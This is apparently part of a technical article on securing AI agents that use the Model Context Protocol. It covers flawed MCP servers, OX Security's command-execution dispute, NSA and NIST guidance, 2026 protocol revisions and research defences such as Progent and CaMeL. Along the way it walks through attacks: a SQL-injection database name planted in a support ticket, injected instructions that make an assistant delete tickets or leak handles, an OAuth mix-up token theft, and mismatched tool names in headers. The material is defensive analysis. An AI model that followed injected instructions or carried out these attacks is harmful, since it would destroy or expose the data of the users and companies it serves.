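### Ordinary flaws in the servers' code

A valid login also doesn't help if the server mishandles the request that follows. Akamai, which sells network and security services, used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and described serious flaws in three. All three connect agents to databases, and web developers have known about these kinds of flaws for decades.

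The server for Apache Doris, a database for fast analysis, was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into text that a program sends to a database. The server did check users' tokens and had a component that examined each query. But it put the database name, which the caller also supplied, in front of the query without checking it. Suppose a caller sends these two values to a simplified version of such a server:

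```
db_name:  support; DELETE FROM customers; --
query:    SELECT status FROM orders
```

The server joins them into one text:

```sql
USE support; DELETE FROM customers; -- ; SELECT status FROM orders
```

The database selects *support*, deletes all the customers and ignores everything after the two dashes as a comment. The query checker in Doris's server looked only at the first part of the text. Because a language model writes the arguments of a tool call, an attacker might not need his own access. He could put the harmful database name in a ticket and try to make the support assistant use it.

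The server for Apache Pinot, another database, required no login when it ran over HTTP, and it checked only that a query began with *SELECT*. Anyone who could reach the server could read any table. The third server, for Alibaba's RDS database service, let anyone who could reach it search descriptions of a database's tables, but not the records themselves.

Apache fixed the Doris server in December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the flaw. StarTree, which makes the Pinot server, added OAuth as an option in October 2025, but Akamai says the weak query check is still in the code. Alibaba decided not to fix its server.

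Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem but doesn't report how many of the 300 had flaws, so these figures don't establish a flaw rate of 1%. Padilla's 68 reports include further SQL injections and cases of server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches an internal address for an attacker. His evidence for one of the forgery cases is that a server took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of 0.3 when he gave it the address where Amazon's cloud keeps machines' credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained anything.

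Akamai recommends requiring a login, checking every argument on the server and giving the server only the database permissions it needs. The injected deletion above would have failed with a read-only database account, though an attacker might still have read other tables. A broker that accepted only known database names would also have blocked the deletion.

### The dispute over local server commands

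In April 2026, the security company OX Security claimed that MCP had a flaw in its basic design. To start a local server, a host runs a command from its settings, such as *npx @courier/parcel-tracking-mcp*. The official MCP development kits run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the connection fails, but the command has already run.

OX's researchers noticed this in GPT Researcher, an application that let users add an MCP server by entering a command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any operating-system command entered there ran on the application's server. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms this way and asked Anthropic to make the kits run only commands on an approved list, or only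 those declared in a manifest.

Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour expected. ITPro quotes Anthropic's reply that this isn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". The mention of a file suggests that this reply was about programming assistants, which list their MCP servers in a settings file. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Cursor's developers gave almost the same answer, that a user must accept any edit to that file. Anthropic also told OX that developers are responsible for checking the input they pass to the kits, and LangChain's developers took the same view. Anthropic later warned in its security policy that developers should use such local connections with caution.

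Whether the user's permission is a good answer depends on who supplies the command and whose computer runs it.

| Who supplies the command | Whose computer runs it | Does asking permission help? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, in her own settings | Hers | There is little to protect, since she could run the command anyway |
| A visitor to a web application | The application's operator's | No, the visitor is the attacker and would approve |
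| An injected instruction that changes a programming assistant's settings | The user's | Yes, if the assistant asks and she understands the command |

In the third case, OX found one programming assistant, Windsurf, where the attack needed no action from the user. OX says Cursor, VS Code and Claude Code are also vulnerable, but that attacking them requires some user interaction.

Anthropic is right that running a command is the purpose of this connection, and that GPT Researcher shouldn't have accepted commands from strangers. But OX has the stronger argument about defaults. If the kits refused unlisted commands, a developer who hadn't thought about the risk would get an error message instead of a security hole. A useful list has to specify the whole command, including its arguments. OX got around an approved list in another product, Upsonic, through the arguments of *npx*, a program that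 downloads and runs other software, so approving *npx* by name allows almost anything to run. Only the operator of each application can write a list that specific.

OX's figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is an estimate, well above what any of the scans found. The scans counted servers that answer over the internet, which are exposed to this attack only if somebody lets strangers choose a command. Smimite, whose team used OX's report to audit its own MCP server, also considers the finding narrower than the headline suggests. The support assistant would be safe as long as customers can't influence its settings and the assistant can't edit them itself.

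### The NSA's complaints and advice

The NSA published its information sheet on MCP a few weeks later, in May 2026. The sheet concentrates on what is specific to MCP, and its main criticism is that the protocol leaves too much to developers. For securing agents in general, it refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance that Australia's Cyber Security Centre released in April.

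Access control is optional in MCP, and the protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity. Many servers that require a login give all users the same access, without separate permissions for reading, changing and deleting data. The NSA wants MCP to let clients and servers exchange information about a user's role when they connect, which it currently can't do. Red Hat's gateway works around this by putting roles into the employee's token, but only for servers behind it.

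In the sheet, the NSA criticizes MCP for relying on OAuth's bearer tokens without requiring developers to let them expire, replace them or revoke them. It also objects that trusted servers can change without new approval, which makes rug pulls possible, and that many servers keep few logs or none.

Most of its nine recommendations are already common advice for other software. It advises organisations to choose MCP projects that are still maintained, keep an inventory of their servers with version numbers, install security updates and check every argument of a tool call. Several of the recommendations would change how the company runs the support assistant.

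- **Separate tools by the sensitivity of their data.** A server for public weather data shouldn't share an environment with the customer database. The NSA prefers a locally run server for private data.
- **Restrict outgoing connections.** A filtering proxy would let the mail server contact only the addresses it needs. This could have stopped an attacker's server from receiving data directly, but not an email sent through the permitted mail service.
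- **Run each tool in a sandbox**, an isolated environment with its own limits on files and network access. A hijacked ticket server then couldn't read the database server's password from the same machine.
- **Treat every tool's output as untrusted.** Software should inspect it for injected instructions before another tool or model receives it.
- **Log every call**, with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where possible, a hash of the result. The company could then show later which record the assistant read and for whom.
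- **Scan the company's own network** for MCP servers that nobody approved or that answer without a login.

The NSA also recommends signing individual messages and giving them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter a message or resend it later. This is harder to adopt than its other recommendations because the version of MCP the sheet discusses has no standard format for such signatures. The developers of a client and a server would have to agree on one.

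The NSA is less enthusiastic about brokers than the companies that sell them. It describes MCP-aware proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises caution when they handle sensitive data. The sheet contains no tests and predates the July 2026 protocol revision. Its advice is non-binding and intended mainly for US national security systems and defence contractors.

### NIST's open questions

The NSA's advice assumes that a company can tell its agents apart and knows whom each one is working for. In their February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish this, including whether an agent should have a permanent identity or a new one for each task. An investigator can follow the support assistant's behaviour over months if its identity is permanent. If the assistant instead received a new identity for each ticket, the company could grant permissions for that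 ticket alone and have them expire with the identity, but it would have to issue and record thousands of identities.

The paper also asks how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action and how it might communicate the intent behind it. The server in the WhatsApp case lacked this information. But an agent's own statement of intent would be weak evidence, because an injected instruction can change that statement too. Other questions are how to link an agent's actions to the person who approved them, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded.

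Booth and colleagues propose to build on existing standards where they can. Besides MCP and OAuth, they list SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which lets a company create and delete accounts across many systems automatically. SCIM could remove all of the support assistant's accounts on the day the company retires it. They also list Next Generation Access Control, a standard that represents users, data and rules as a connected graph and can change permissions in response to events. This could suit an assistant whose permissions should depend on which ticket is open.

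The proposed project would also track where an agent's instructions and data came from, so that a policy could, for example, treat an email differently if the assistant had just read text written by a stranger.

NIST accepted comments on the paper until 2 April 2026. It plans to produce a practice guide based on working examples, which its engineers would build from commercial products for uses such as office work, security analysis and software development. The first phase would cover only agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they reach. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so a company whose agent, like the courier's, takes requests from agents the company doesn't control would need other guidance.

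## November 2025 to July 2026: central approval and a protocol without sessions

The 25 November 2025 version of MCP gave unfamiliar clients a new way to identify themselves. In June 2026, a month after the NSA published its guidance, an extension that lets employers approve connections for their staff became stable. The 28 July 2026 version tightened the login steps and removed sessions from the protocol.

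### How an unfamiliar client identifies itself

An authorization server must identify the application requesting a token so it can name the application on the consent page and send the login code to the right address. Developers often can't register an MCP client manually in advance. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) notes that the server may not have existed when the client was released.

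The usual alternative was dynamic registration, the automatic method in the seven login steps of June 2025. The client sends its name and the addresses where it wants to receive codes, and the authorization server stores them and returns a new client ID. Carleton and Parecki object that the authorization server must maintain a database that can grow without limit, decide when entries expire, and trust whatever a client claims about itself. Trusting those claims caused the most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' later tests.

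Carleton and Parecki proposed client ID metadata documents instead. The client's developer publishes a short file on the web, and the file's address serves as the client ID. The support assistant's file might look like this:

```json
{"client_id": "https://support.example/oauth/client.json",
 "client_name": "Support Assistant",
 "redirect_uris": ["https://support.example/oauth/callback"]}
```

When the assistant starts a login, the authorization server fetches the file. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the server must check that the *client_id* in the file exactly matches the file's address, and that the login code will go to an address listed in the file. An attacker can copy the file to his own domain, but his client ID then contains that domain. To receive the real assistant's login codes at his own address, he would have to change the file on support.example.

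| | Dynamic registration | Metadata document |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID | A new string from each authorization server | One web address, the same everywhere |
| Who stores the client's details | Every authorization server | The client's developer |
| Evidence for the details | The client's own claim | Control of a web domain |

An authorization server can therefore accept any client with such an address, or only clients from domains its operator trusts. Carleton and Parecki expect the stricter policy to be popular, since there are far more MCP servers than clients.

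The documents don't protect programs on a user's computer nearly as well. A desktop client typically receives its authorization code at a local address such as *http://localhost:3000/callback*, and any program on the machine can listen there. A malicious program can present the real client's document and collect the code, while the user sees the real client's name on the consent page. Dynamic registration has the same weakness, but the documents add a risk of server-side request forgery, because the authorization server fetches an address that a stranger supplied. Carleton and Parecki advise checking the address and fetching the document only after the user has logged in.

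The November 2025 version recommended metadata documents and made dynamic registration optional. The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, keeping it only for authorization servers that don't support the documents yet. According to the Model Context Protocol list of deprecated features, no version released before 28 July 2027 can drop it. Until then, a server that leaves it switched on keeps the flaw that Zhou and colleagues found.

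### Approval by the employer

Metadata documents identify the client, but each employee still has to approve each server. For 200 support staff and 10 servers, that means 2,000 approvals. Enterprise-Managed Authorization replaces them with a policy at the company's identity provider. Carleton (2026) announced it as stable on 18 June in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*.

Suppose the company rents its ticketing system from a vendor, which runs the ticket server and its authorization server. Employees already sign in to both the support assistant and the ticketing system through the company's identity provider. The extension depends on both systems trusting that provider, and works as follows.

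1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The assistant keeps the ID token from this login, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to the ticket server. The identity provider checks the company's policy, which can depend on her group, her role and the circumstances of the login. If the policy allows the access, the identity provider returns a signed grant called an ID-JAG, short for Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant.
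3. The assistant presents the grant to the vendor's authorization server, along with its own client credentials. The authorization server checks both, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
4. The assistant calls the ticket server with the access token.

Only the sign-in needs a browser. The ticket server would refuse the ID-JAG itself, which is useful only for obtaining an access token. Its main fields, in the format of Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, might be:

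```json
{"iss": "https://login.company.example",
 "sub": "employee-117",
 "aud": "https://auth.tickets.example",
 "resource": "https://mcp.tickets.example",
 "client_id": "https://support.example/oauth/client.json",
 "scope": "tickets:read",
 "iat": 1791331200,
 "exp": 1791331500}
```

| Field | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| *iss* | The identity provider that signed the grant | The vendor's authorization server, against the providers it trusts |
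| *sub* | The employee | The vendor's authorization server, which finds her account |
| *aud* | The authorization server that may redeem the grant | That authorization server, which must find its own identifier there |
| *resource* | The ticket server | The identity provider and the authorization server, under their policies |
| *client_id* | The assistant | The authorization server, which compares it with the client that has just authenticated |
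| *scope* | The permissions | The identity provider and then the authorization server, either of which may reduce them |
| *iat*, *exp* | When the grant was issued and when it expires | The authorization server |

Because of the *client_id* check, a thief who steals a grant also needs the assistant's credentials to redeem it. Parecki and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for clients that can keep a credential secret, and the ordinary browser login for others.

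The *resource* field is optional. WorkOS, which sells login services, points out in *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) that an authorization server can't determine which MCP server to name as the token's audience if the grant omits this field, so its operator has to choose a default or refuse the request. WorkOS also warns that if the vendor matches employees to existing accounts by email alone, a new employee who inherits a former employee's address gets that person's account. The extension's documentation recommends using *sub* as the main identifier and email only to find accounts that predate the extension.

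The grant also gives little information about the agent. Parecki and colleagues allow an *act* field for whoever is acting on the employee's behalf, but leave the rules for it to later work. Two agents running in the same application would therefore look the same to the vendor unless the application gave them separate client IDs. For an assistant that works overnight, an identity provider may accept a refresh token from the employee's last sign-in instead of a fresh ID token, so she does not need to be present.

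According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic and Microsoft added it to Claude and VS Code. Atlassian, Figma and Linear were among the first to support it in their servers. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, September 2026) describes an implementation for Keycloak, the identity provider in Red Hat's gateway example.

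### What the employee no longer approves

The employer can set policy in one place and gets a record of which connections the identity provider allowed. Employees can't connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, because they no longer pick an account.

This would have stopped the attacker whose parcel-tracking server used the company's own login page. The identity provider would have found no policy for his server and issued no grant. But the company would also have had to block the ordinary login, or the employee could still have approved the server herself.

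In exchange, she loses the consent page, where she could have noticed something odd and declined. WorkOS thinks this is the right choice for companies but warns server operators not to count on that page as a safeguard. It was always a weak one, because people click through such pages. But an employee who approved too much exposed only her own access, whereas an administrator who grants *tickets:write* to the wrong group gives it to everyone in that group at their next login.

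The identity provider also can't monitor what happens after step 3. Aptible's *MCP's new enterprise auth solves the easy problem* quotes the extension's statement that the provider's view "does not extend to the actual MCP traffic". The company's records could show that the assistant got a token at nine o'clock, but not that it then read 400 customers' tickets. Aptible, which runs its own MCP gateway, argues that agents should have less access than the people who created them. An identity provider can reduce the assistant's overall access by granting it fewer scopes, but only a server or broker can restrict a particular call.

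### When an employee leaves

An administrator can end an employee's access at the identity provider, "taking effect immediately across all MCP clients", according to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. This immediately blocks new grants, but access tokens already issued may still work, because they come from the vendor's authorization server and are normally valid until they expire.

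The delay can be long. Parecki and colleagues advise against issuing refresh tokens for these grants, but a client may redeem the same grant again until it expires. If a grant lasts *G* and an access token lasts *A*, the employee's access can continue for up to *G* + *A* after the identity provider issues her last grant. The draft's examples use 300 seconds for the grant and 86,400 seconds for the access token, a total of 24 hours and 5 minutes. With the same grant lifetime and ten-minute access tokens, the limit would be 15 minutes.

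The example values, which are not recommendations, show that how soon access ends depends more on the token lifetime the vendor chooses than on how quickly the company's administrator acts. To cut off access at once, the vendor has to revoke the token or check on each call whether the employee's account is still open. The company could use SCIM, one of the standards on NIST's list, to tell the vendor to close the account.

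### The mix-up attack

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes to authorization in the July 2026 version, and none introduces an idea new to OAuth. Some fix existing problems. For example, desktop clients that register dynamically must now declare their application type, because authorization servers had been rejecting their local addresses. The issuer check, which follows the RFC 9207 standard, blocks a serious attack.

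Suppose the parcel-tracking server's metadata names an authorization server that the attacker runs, instead of the company's login server.

1. The assistant opens the employee's browser at the attacker's authorization server.
2. The attacker redirects the browser to the company's login server. He copies the assistant's client ID and PKCE hash into the new request, but names the customer-database server as the resource.
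3. The employee sees her usual login page and approves. The login server sends her browser back to the assistant with a code.
4. The assistant assumes that the code came from the attacker's authorization server, where it started the login, and sends the code and the PKCE secret there.
5. The attacker redeems both at the company's login server and receives a token for the customer database.

PKCE doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker has the secret that matches the hash. The audience check doesn't stop it either, because the token really is for the customer database. The attack fails if the assistant has to prove its identity to the login server with its own key, but many clients don't have one.

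With the issuer check, the company's login server adds its own identifier, *iss*, to the response in step 3. The assistant recorded the attacker's authorization server as the expected issuer before it opened the browser. The two identifiers differ, so the assistant must discard the code without sending it anywhere.

The protection works only if the company's login server sends *iss*, which the Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require. A client must reject a response without *iss* if the authorization server's metadata lists *iss* as supported, but in this attack the assistant reads the attacker's metadata, and the attacker can leave that entry out. If the company's login server doesn't send *iss*, the assistant then accepts the response and the attack still works. The company should therefore check that its login server sends *iss*.

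Another July change ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. Without this rule, if someone broke into the ticket server and changed its metadata to name a new authorization server, a careless client might send its existing ID and password there. The client must now register again or, if a developer registered it by hand, should report an error. Metadata documents are exempt because their addresses aren't secret and work at any authorization server. That also makes a mix-up attack easier, because the attacker doesn't have to find out which client ID the assistant uses at the company's login server.

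### Permissions that accumulate

A client can avoid asking for every scope at the start. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) lists incremental consent among that version's additions. If the assistant has permission to read tickets and tries to answer one, the ticket server can refuse and name the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
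                         scope="tickets:write"
```

The client then requests a new token and retries the call, a few times at most. The specification calls this step-up authorization. The required scopes can depend on the call's arguments, so a server could require an extra scope for refunds above a certain amount.

The July version settled that the new request should combine the scopes the client has requested so far (*S*) with those the server now requires (*R*). The server may list only the scopes the current call needs, and a client that requested just those would lose its other permissions and have to ask the employee again at the next call. Because each new request is for *S* ∪ *R*, the set of requested scopes never shrinks.

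| What the assistant does | Scope the server demands | Scopes the assistant then requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a ticket | *tickets:read* | *tickets:read* |
| Answers it | *tickets:write* | *tickets:read*, *tickets:write* |
| Deletes a duplicate | *tickets:delete* | *tickets:read*, *tickets:write*, *tickets:delete* |
| Reads the next ticket | None | No new request, and the token still covers all three |

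If the next ticket contains an injected instruction to delete other tickets, the assistant already has permission to delete them. The specification has no corresponding step for giving up a scope. It is also inconsistent about what *S* contains, referring in one passage to scopes the client was previously granted and in another to scopes it previously requested. Under the second wording, a permission the employee declined would appear again on the next consent page.

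An injected instruction can also start a step-up by making the model call a tool that needs a new scope. With the ordinary login, the employee would see an unexpected request to delete tickets and might refuse it. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the request would presumably go to the identity provider, which would approve it without asking her if her role allowed it. A more careful client could keep the deletion scope in a separate, short-lived token and discard it after use, because the specification lets clients handle a missing scope in other appropriate ways.

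### Requests without a session

Before July 2026, a client and server began with an exchange of messages in which they agreed on a protocol version and features. The server could then assign a session ID, which the client repeated in later requests. The July version removed both. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's name and features, so any copy of a server can answer it without knowing what came before. A call to the customer-database server might look like this:

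```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: lookup_customer

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "lookup_customer",
   "arguments": {"customer_id": "4471"},
   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
     {"name": "support-assistant", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

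The main purpose was to make large servers easier to run, but the change also helps brokers. The *Mcp-Method* and *Mcp-Name* headers contain the method and the tool's name, so a broker can apply a rule about tools without parsing the message. Red Hat's gateway previously had to copy the tool's name into a header. The client's name in the message is unverified, so the broker should identify the caller from the token.

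The tool's name now appears twice, so an attacker with a valid token and his own client could write *lookup_customer* in the header and *delete_customer* in the body. A broker that reads only headers would permit the call, and the server would delete the customer. The server has to compare the two names and reject the request if they differ. If the servers behind a broker might not make this check, the broker should read the body too. It has to read the body anyway to enforce rules about arguments, such as the one that limits whom the assistant may email, because these two headers don't contain the recipient's address.

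### Whether the duties moved to developers

Some servers still have to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished damage claim. According to the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server should do this with a handle, a string that one tool returns and the model passes back as an argument in later calls. The maintainers prefer this to a hidden session because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

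In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, considers that visibility a danger. Kale argues that the new version moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run. An instruction injected into a ticket could make the model reveal a handle or use one the attacker supplied, and in Kale's view anyone who has a handle can exploit it.

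That depends on what the server checks. Suppose the claims server issues the handle *claim-8812* to the employee's assistant.

| Attack | If the server checks only the handle | If it also checks that the handle belongs to the token's user |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker obtains *claim-8812* and uses it from his own account | He can read the claim | The server refuses |
| He plants a handle from his own account in a ticket, and the assistant adds a customer's details to it | He can read the details | The server refuses |
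| He makes the assistant swap the handles of two claims, both opened for the same employee | The details go into the wrong claim | The details still go into the wrong claim |

Kale is right that the model can now leak something it previously never saw, and that each server's developer has to write the check in the right-hand column. But the protocol didn't perform these checks before either. The NSA complained in May, when MCP still had sessions, that the protocol didn't tie a session to an identity. Clients also had to send their access token with every HTTP request, so a server that checked permissions only at the start of a session was already making a mistake. Sessions didn't provide the narrower permissions listed in the last row either.

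Kale's other examples concern extensions. MCP Apps lets a server send a small web page for the client to display. An attacker might hide a script in the page, but the client limits the damage by isolating the page. For the extension that handles long-running tasks, Kale wants servers to link each task to an identity, much as A2A 1.0 requires an agent to check a caller's right to a task. Developers take on these duties only if they adopt the extensions.

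The July version also makes it easier to build tools that check with the user during a call. A tool can now return a question for the user, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The announcement quotes the head of product at the database company Supabase, who welcomes this as a way to confirm queries that would delete data. The server still has to trust that the client asked a person.

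### The NSA's complaints after the July version

The changes answer the NSA's criticism only in part.

| Complaint in May 2026 | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access control is optional | It is still optional |
| The protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity | There are no protocol sessions, and servers that use authorization receive a token with each request |
| Clients and servers can't exchange a user's role | The identity provider can apply roles before it issues a grant, if both sides support the extension |
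| MCP relies on bearer tokens without requiring developers to let them expire or revoke them | It still uses bearer tokens, though the ID-JAG draft has an option for tying tokens to a client's key |
| A trusted server can change without new approval | The release announcement mentions no new approval step |
| Many servers keep few logs | The identity provider can record grants, but servers or brokers still have to record calls |

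The changes most help companies whose identity provider, clients and servers all support the new extension. A developer who puts a server on the internet without a login still complies with MCP, as did the operators of the open servers in Zhou and colleagues' scan.

The maintainers expect a future version to require authorization servers to send *iss*, and they plan to remove dynamic registration. Neither change would make authorization mandatory. Under their new deprecation policy, developers get at least twelve months' notice before a deprecated feature is removed.

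## 2025 to late 2026: deciding permission action by action

A broker can refuse an email to the wrong address, but it usually lacks information about whose data the email contains and whether the employee's request called for one. Several research systems add this information to the decision. They apply zero trust to each action an agent takes. Under zero trust, a caller is not trusted just because of its place in the network.

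The term often covers less than that. Wang, Raskar and colleagues (2025), in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice*, describe "Zero Trust Agentic Access" mainly as a check of an agent's identity and claimed skills before anyone works with it. The support assistant would pass such a check and could still email one customer's record to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls for access decisions that adapt to the context as well as to the agent's identity and whoever delegated the task, because agents find tools and other agents while they work.

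The support assistant would then have only the permissions that its open ticket requires, and the company could withdraw them before the ticket closes. Permission to send an email would depend on what the assistant had already read, and a log would record each decision and the request that justified it.

### Progent: rules for tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between an agent and its tools, as a broker does, but uses a new set of rules for each task. For example, an employee might tell the assistant to answer ticket 812, which customer 2093 wrote.

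1. A language model receives the employee's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. Nobody has opened the ticket yet, so its text can't influence this step.
2. When the assistant's model requests a call, ordinary software compares the tool and its arguments with the policy. Rules that forbid a call come before rules that permit one, and a call that matches no rule fails. The assistant gets an explanation and can try another way.
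3. After the call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change. It sees the request and the call but not the result. If a change seems necessary, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the two policies. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it needs approval.

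In simplified notation, the policy after the assistant has read the ticket might be:

```
allow read_ticket      when id == 812
allow lookup_customer  when id == 2093
allow send_email       when to == "customer2093@mail.example"
```

A policy can change automatically only if the new version permits no call that the old one prohibited. Replacing one permitted email recipient with another therefore needs approval, even though the number of recipients stays the same. Permissions can't expand between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This doesn't limit the first policy, so if that policy permits email to anyone, later policies can too.

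Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB has ten scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the policies and, except in the last row, ran the agent.

| Test | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
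| AgentDojo, first policy never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |

These results are from 2025, and the models are now old. In every row except the second and third, Progent approved all expansions automatically, to imitate a user who agrees to everything. The low rates in these automatically approved rows therefore show how well a model wrote the policies, without help from the approval step. On AgentDojo, the researchers also permitted all non-sensitive read-only tools, so the test barely measures whether Progent can stop an agent from reading too much.

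Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. They show this in charts and don't state the percentages.

### CaMeL: following the data

Progent's rules can restrict an email's recipient, but they don't record where the email's text came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, records that source. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and extends it.

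CaMeL divides the work between two language models, an arrangement that Willison had proposed in 2023. The privileged model sees only the employee's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the calls. For ticket 812 the plan might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(812)
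record = lookup_customer(ticket.customer_id)
reply = query_ai_assistant(f"Answer {ticket.text} using {record}", str)
send_email(to=record.email, body=reply)
```

The third line calls the quarantined model. An instruction hidden in the ticket can change what that model writes into *reply*, but it can't add a line to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the ticket. If the right steps depend on what the customer wants, the plan has to cover each case in advance.

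Hidden text can still put false data into a legitimate step. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access. Before each tool call, a Python function for that tool checks the labels on the arguments and permits or refuses the call.

The company could require that an email's recipient be allowed to read everything that went into the message. If the message draws on values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and *R*(*v*) is the set of people who may read *v*, the recipient must belong to *R*(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*v*ₙ). Ticket 812 and record 2093 both list customer 2093 as a reader, so the reply can go to her. A message that also drew on customer 4471's record could go to neither customer. This rule is close to the confinement that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

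As a result, CaMeL leaves some legitimate tasks unfinished. Tallam and Miller (2025) write in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that by default it refuses any call whose arguments depend on untrusted data, and that it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Their reference for the 67% leads to an unrelated paper about poisoned training data, so the figure may be unreliable. They also give no attack rate, so the figure can't be compared with Progent's results. By default, CaMeL would refuse even the honest reply to ticket 812, because the reply depends on the ticket's text. To allow it, the company would have to write an exception, such as the rule about readers.

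Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, list other weaknesses. The second model adds delay and cost. CaMeL trusts the employee's own request, which an attacker may have talked her into making. Information can also leak without appearing in any message. If a plan contacts an outside service once for every order in a customer's record, whoever runs that service can count the orders.

CaMeL also checks a call only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose rules require approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL stops the plan at the last step, after the agent has spent time and money on the analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches every path through them before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it returns the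 offending path so the privileged model can repair the plan. It can also enforce a rule such as "every opened ticket must eventually close", which a check on one call can't express. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan because it assumes loops can run any number of times.

### Certificates made from the user's request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) turns each request into an "intent certificate", a short-lived record of what the request justifies. A certificate can only narrow what the existing access policy allows.

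1. A gateway takes the user's authenticated message and ignores attachments, tool results and earlier output. A model or a set of rules turns the message into a certificate, which contains the types of action requested, limits on records and amounts, a confidence score and an expiry time.
2. The gateway removes every tool that the certificate doesn't justify from the list the agent sees.
3. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate.
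4. It then refuses the call, asks the user to clarify, saves a draft for review, demands a preview or a confirmation, or carries the call out. A risky or uncertain call can't go straight through.

An agent might choose the right tool but the wrong amount, as when a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent tries to create one of 2,350. Step 3 catches this error if the certificate contains the amount.

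Zhu and Wang wrote their own synthetic tasks and ran them with three open-weight models. In one test each model faced 54 attacks.

| Model | Unsafe proposals with all tools visible | With the filtered list | Accepted after the check on each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 44% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 59% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 70% | 0% |

Hiding tools helped only moderately, and most of the protection came from the check on each call. A second test was harder because the models also had to produce the certificates. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe actions (20%), all as drafts that a person would still have to approve, and executed none. In 24 of the 40, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate's limit was missing or too loose.

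The certificates may have contributed little to the result of zero unsafe actions. The underlying access-control system already turned risky changes into drafts, and it also executed no unsafe actions on a separate set of 176 scripted tasks run without certificates.

The agents also completed none of the 108 legitimate trials outright, though 36 ended as drafts. In 67 of the others the model had written a malformed call, so poor models caused more of the failures than excessive caution did. Zhu and Wang then applied a stricter reading of the limits to the recorded trials and found that it would have eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the legitimate ones from 36 to 15.

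### Elastic least privilege

A certificate fixes the limits when the request arrives. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, October 2026) proposes instead that an agent start with a small baseline of permissions and ask for more as it works, at a rising price. The agent's owner sets an outer limit, and the organisation's security staff specify combinations of permissions that the agent must never hold.

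One forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending data out or changing something, much like Willison's lethal trifecta. The session keeps each of these properties after the permission ends, because the text the model read is still in its context.

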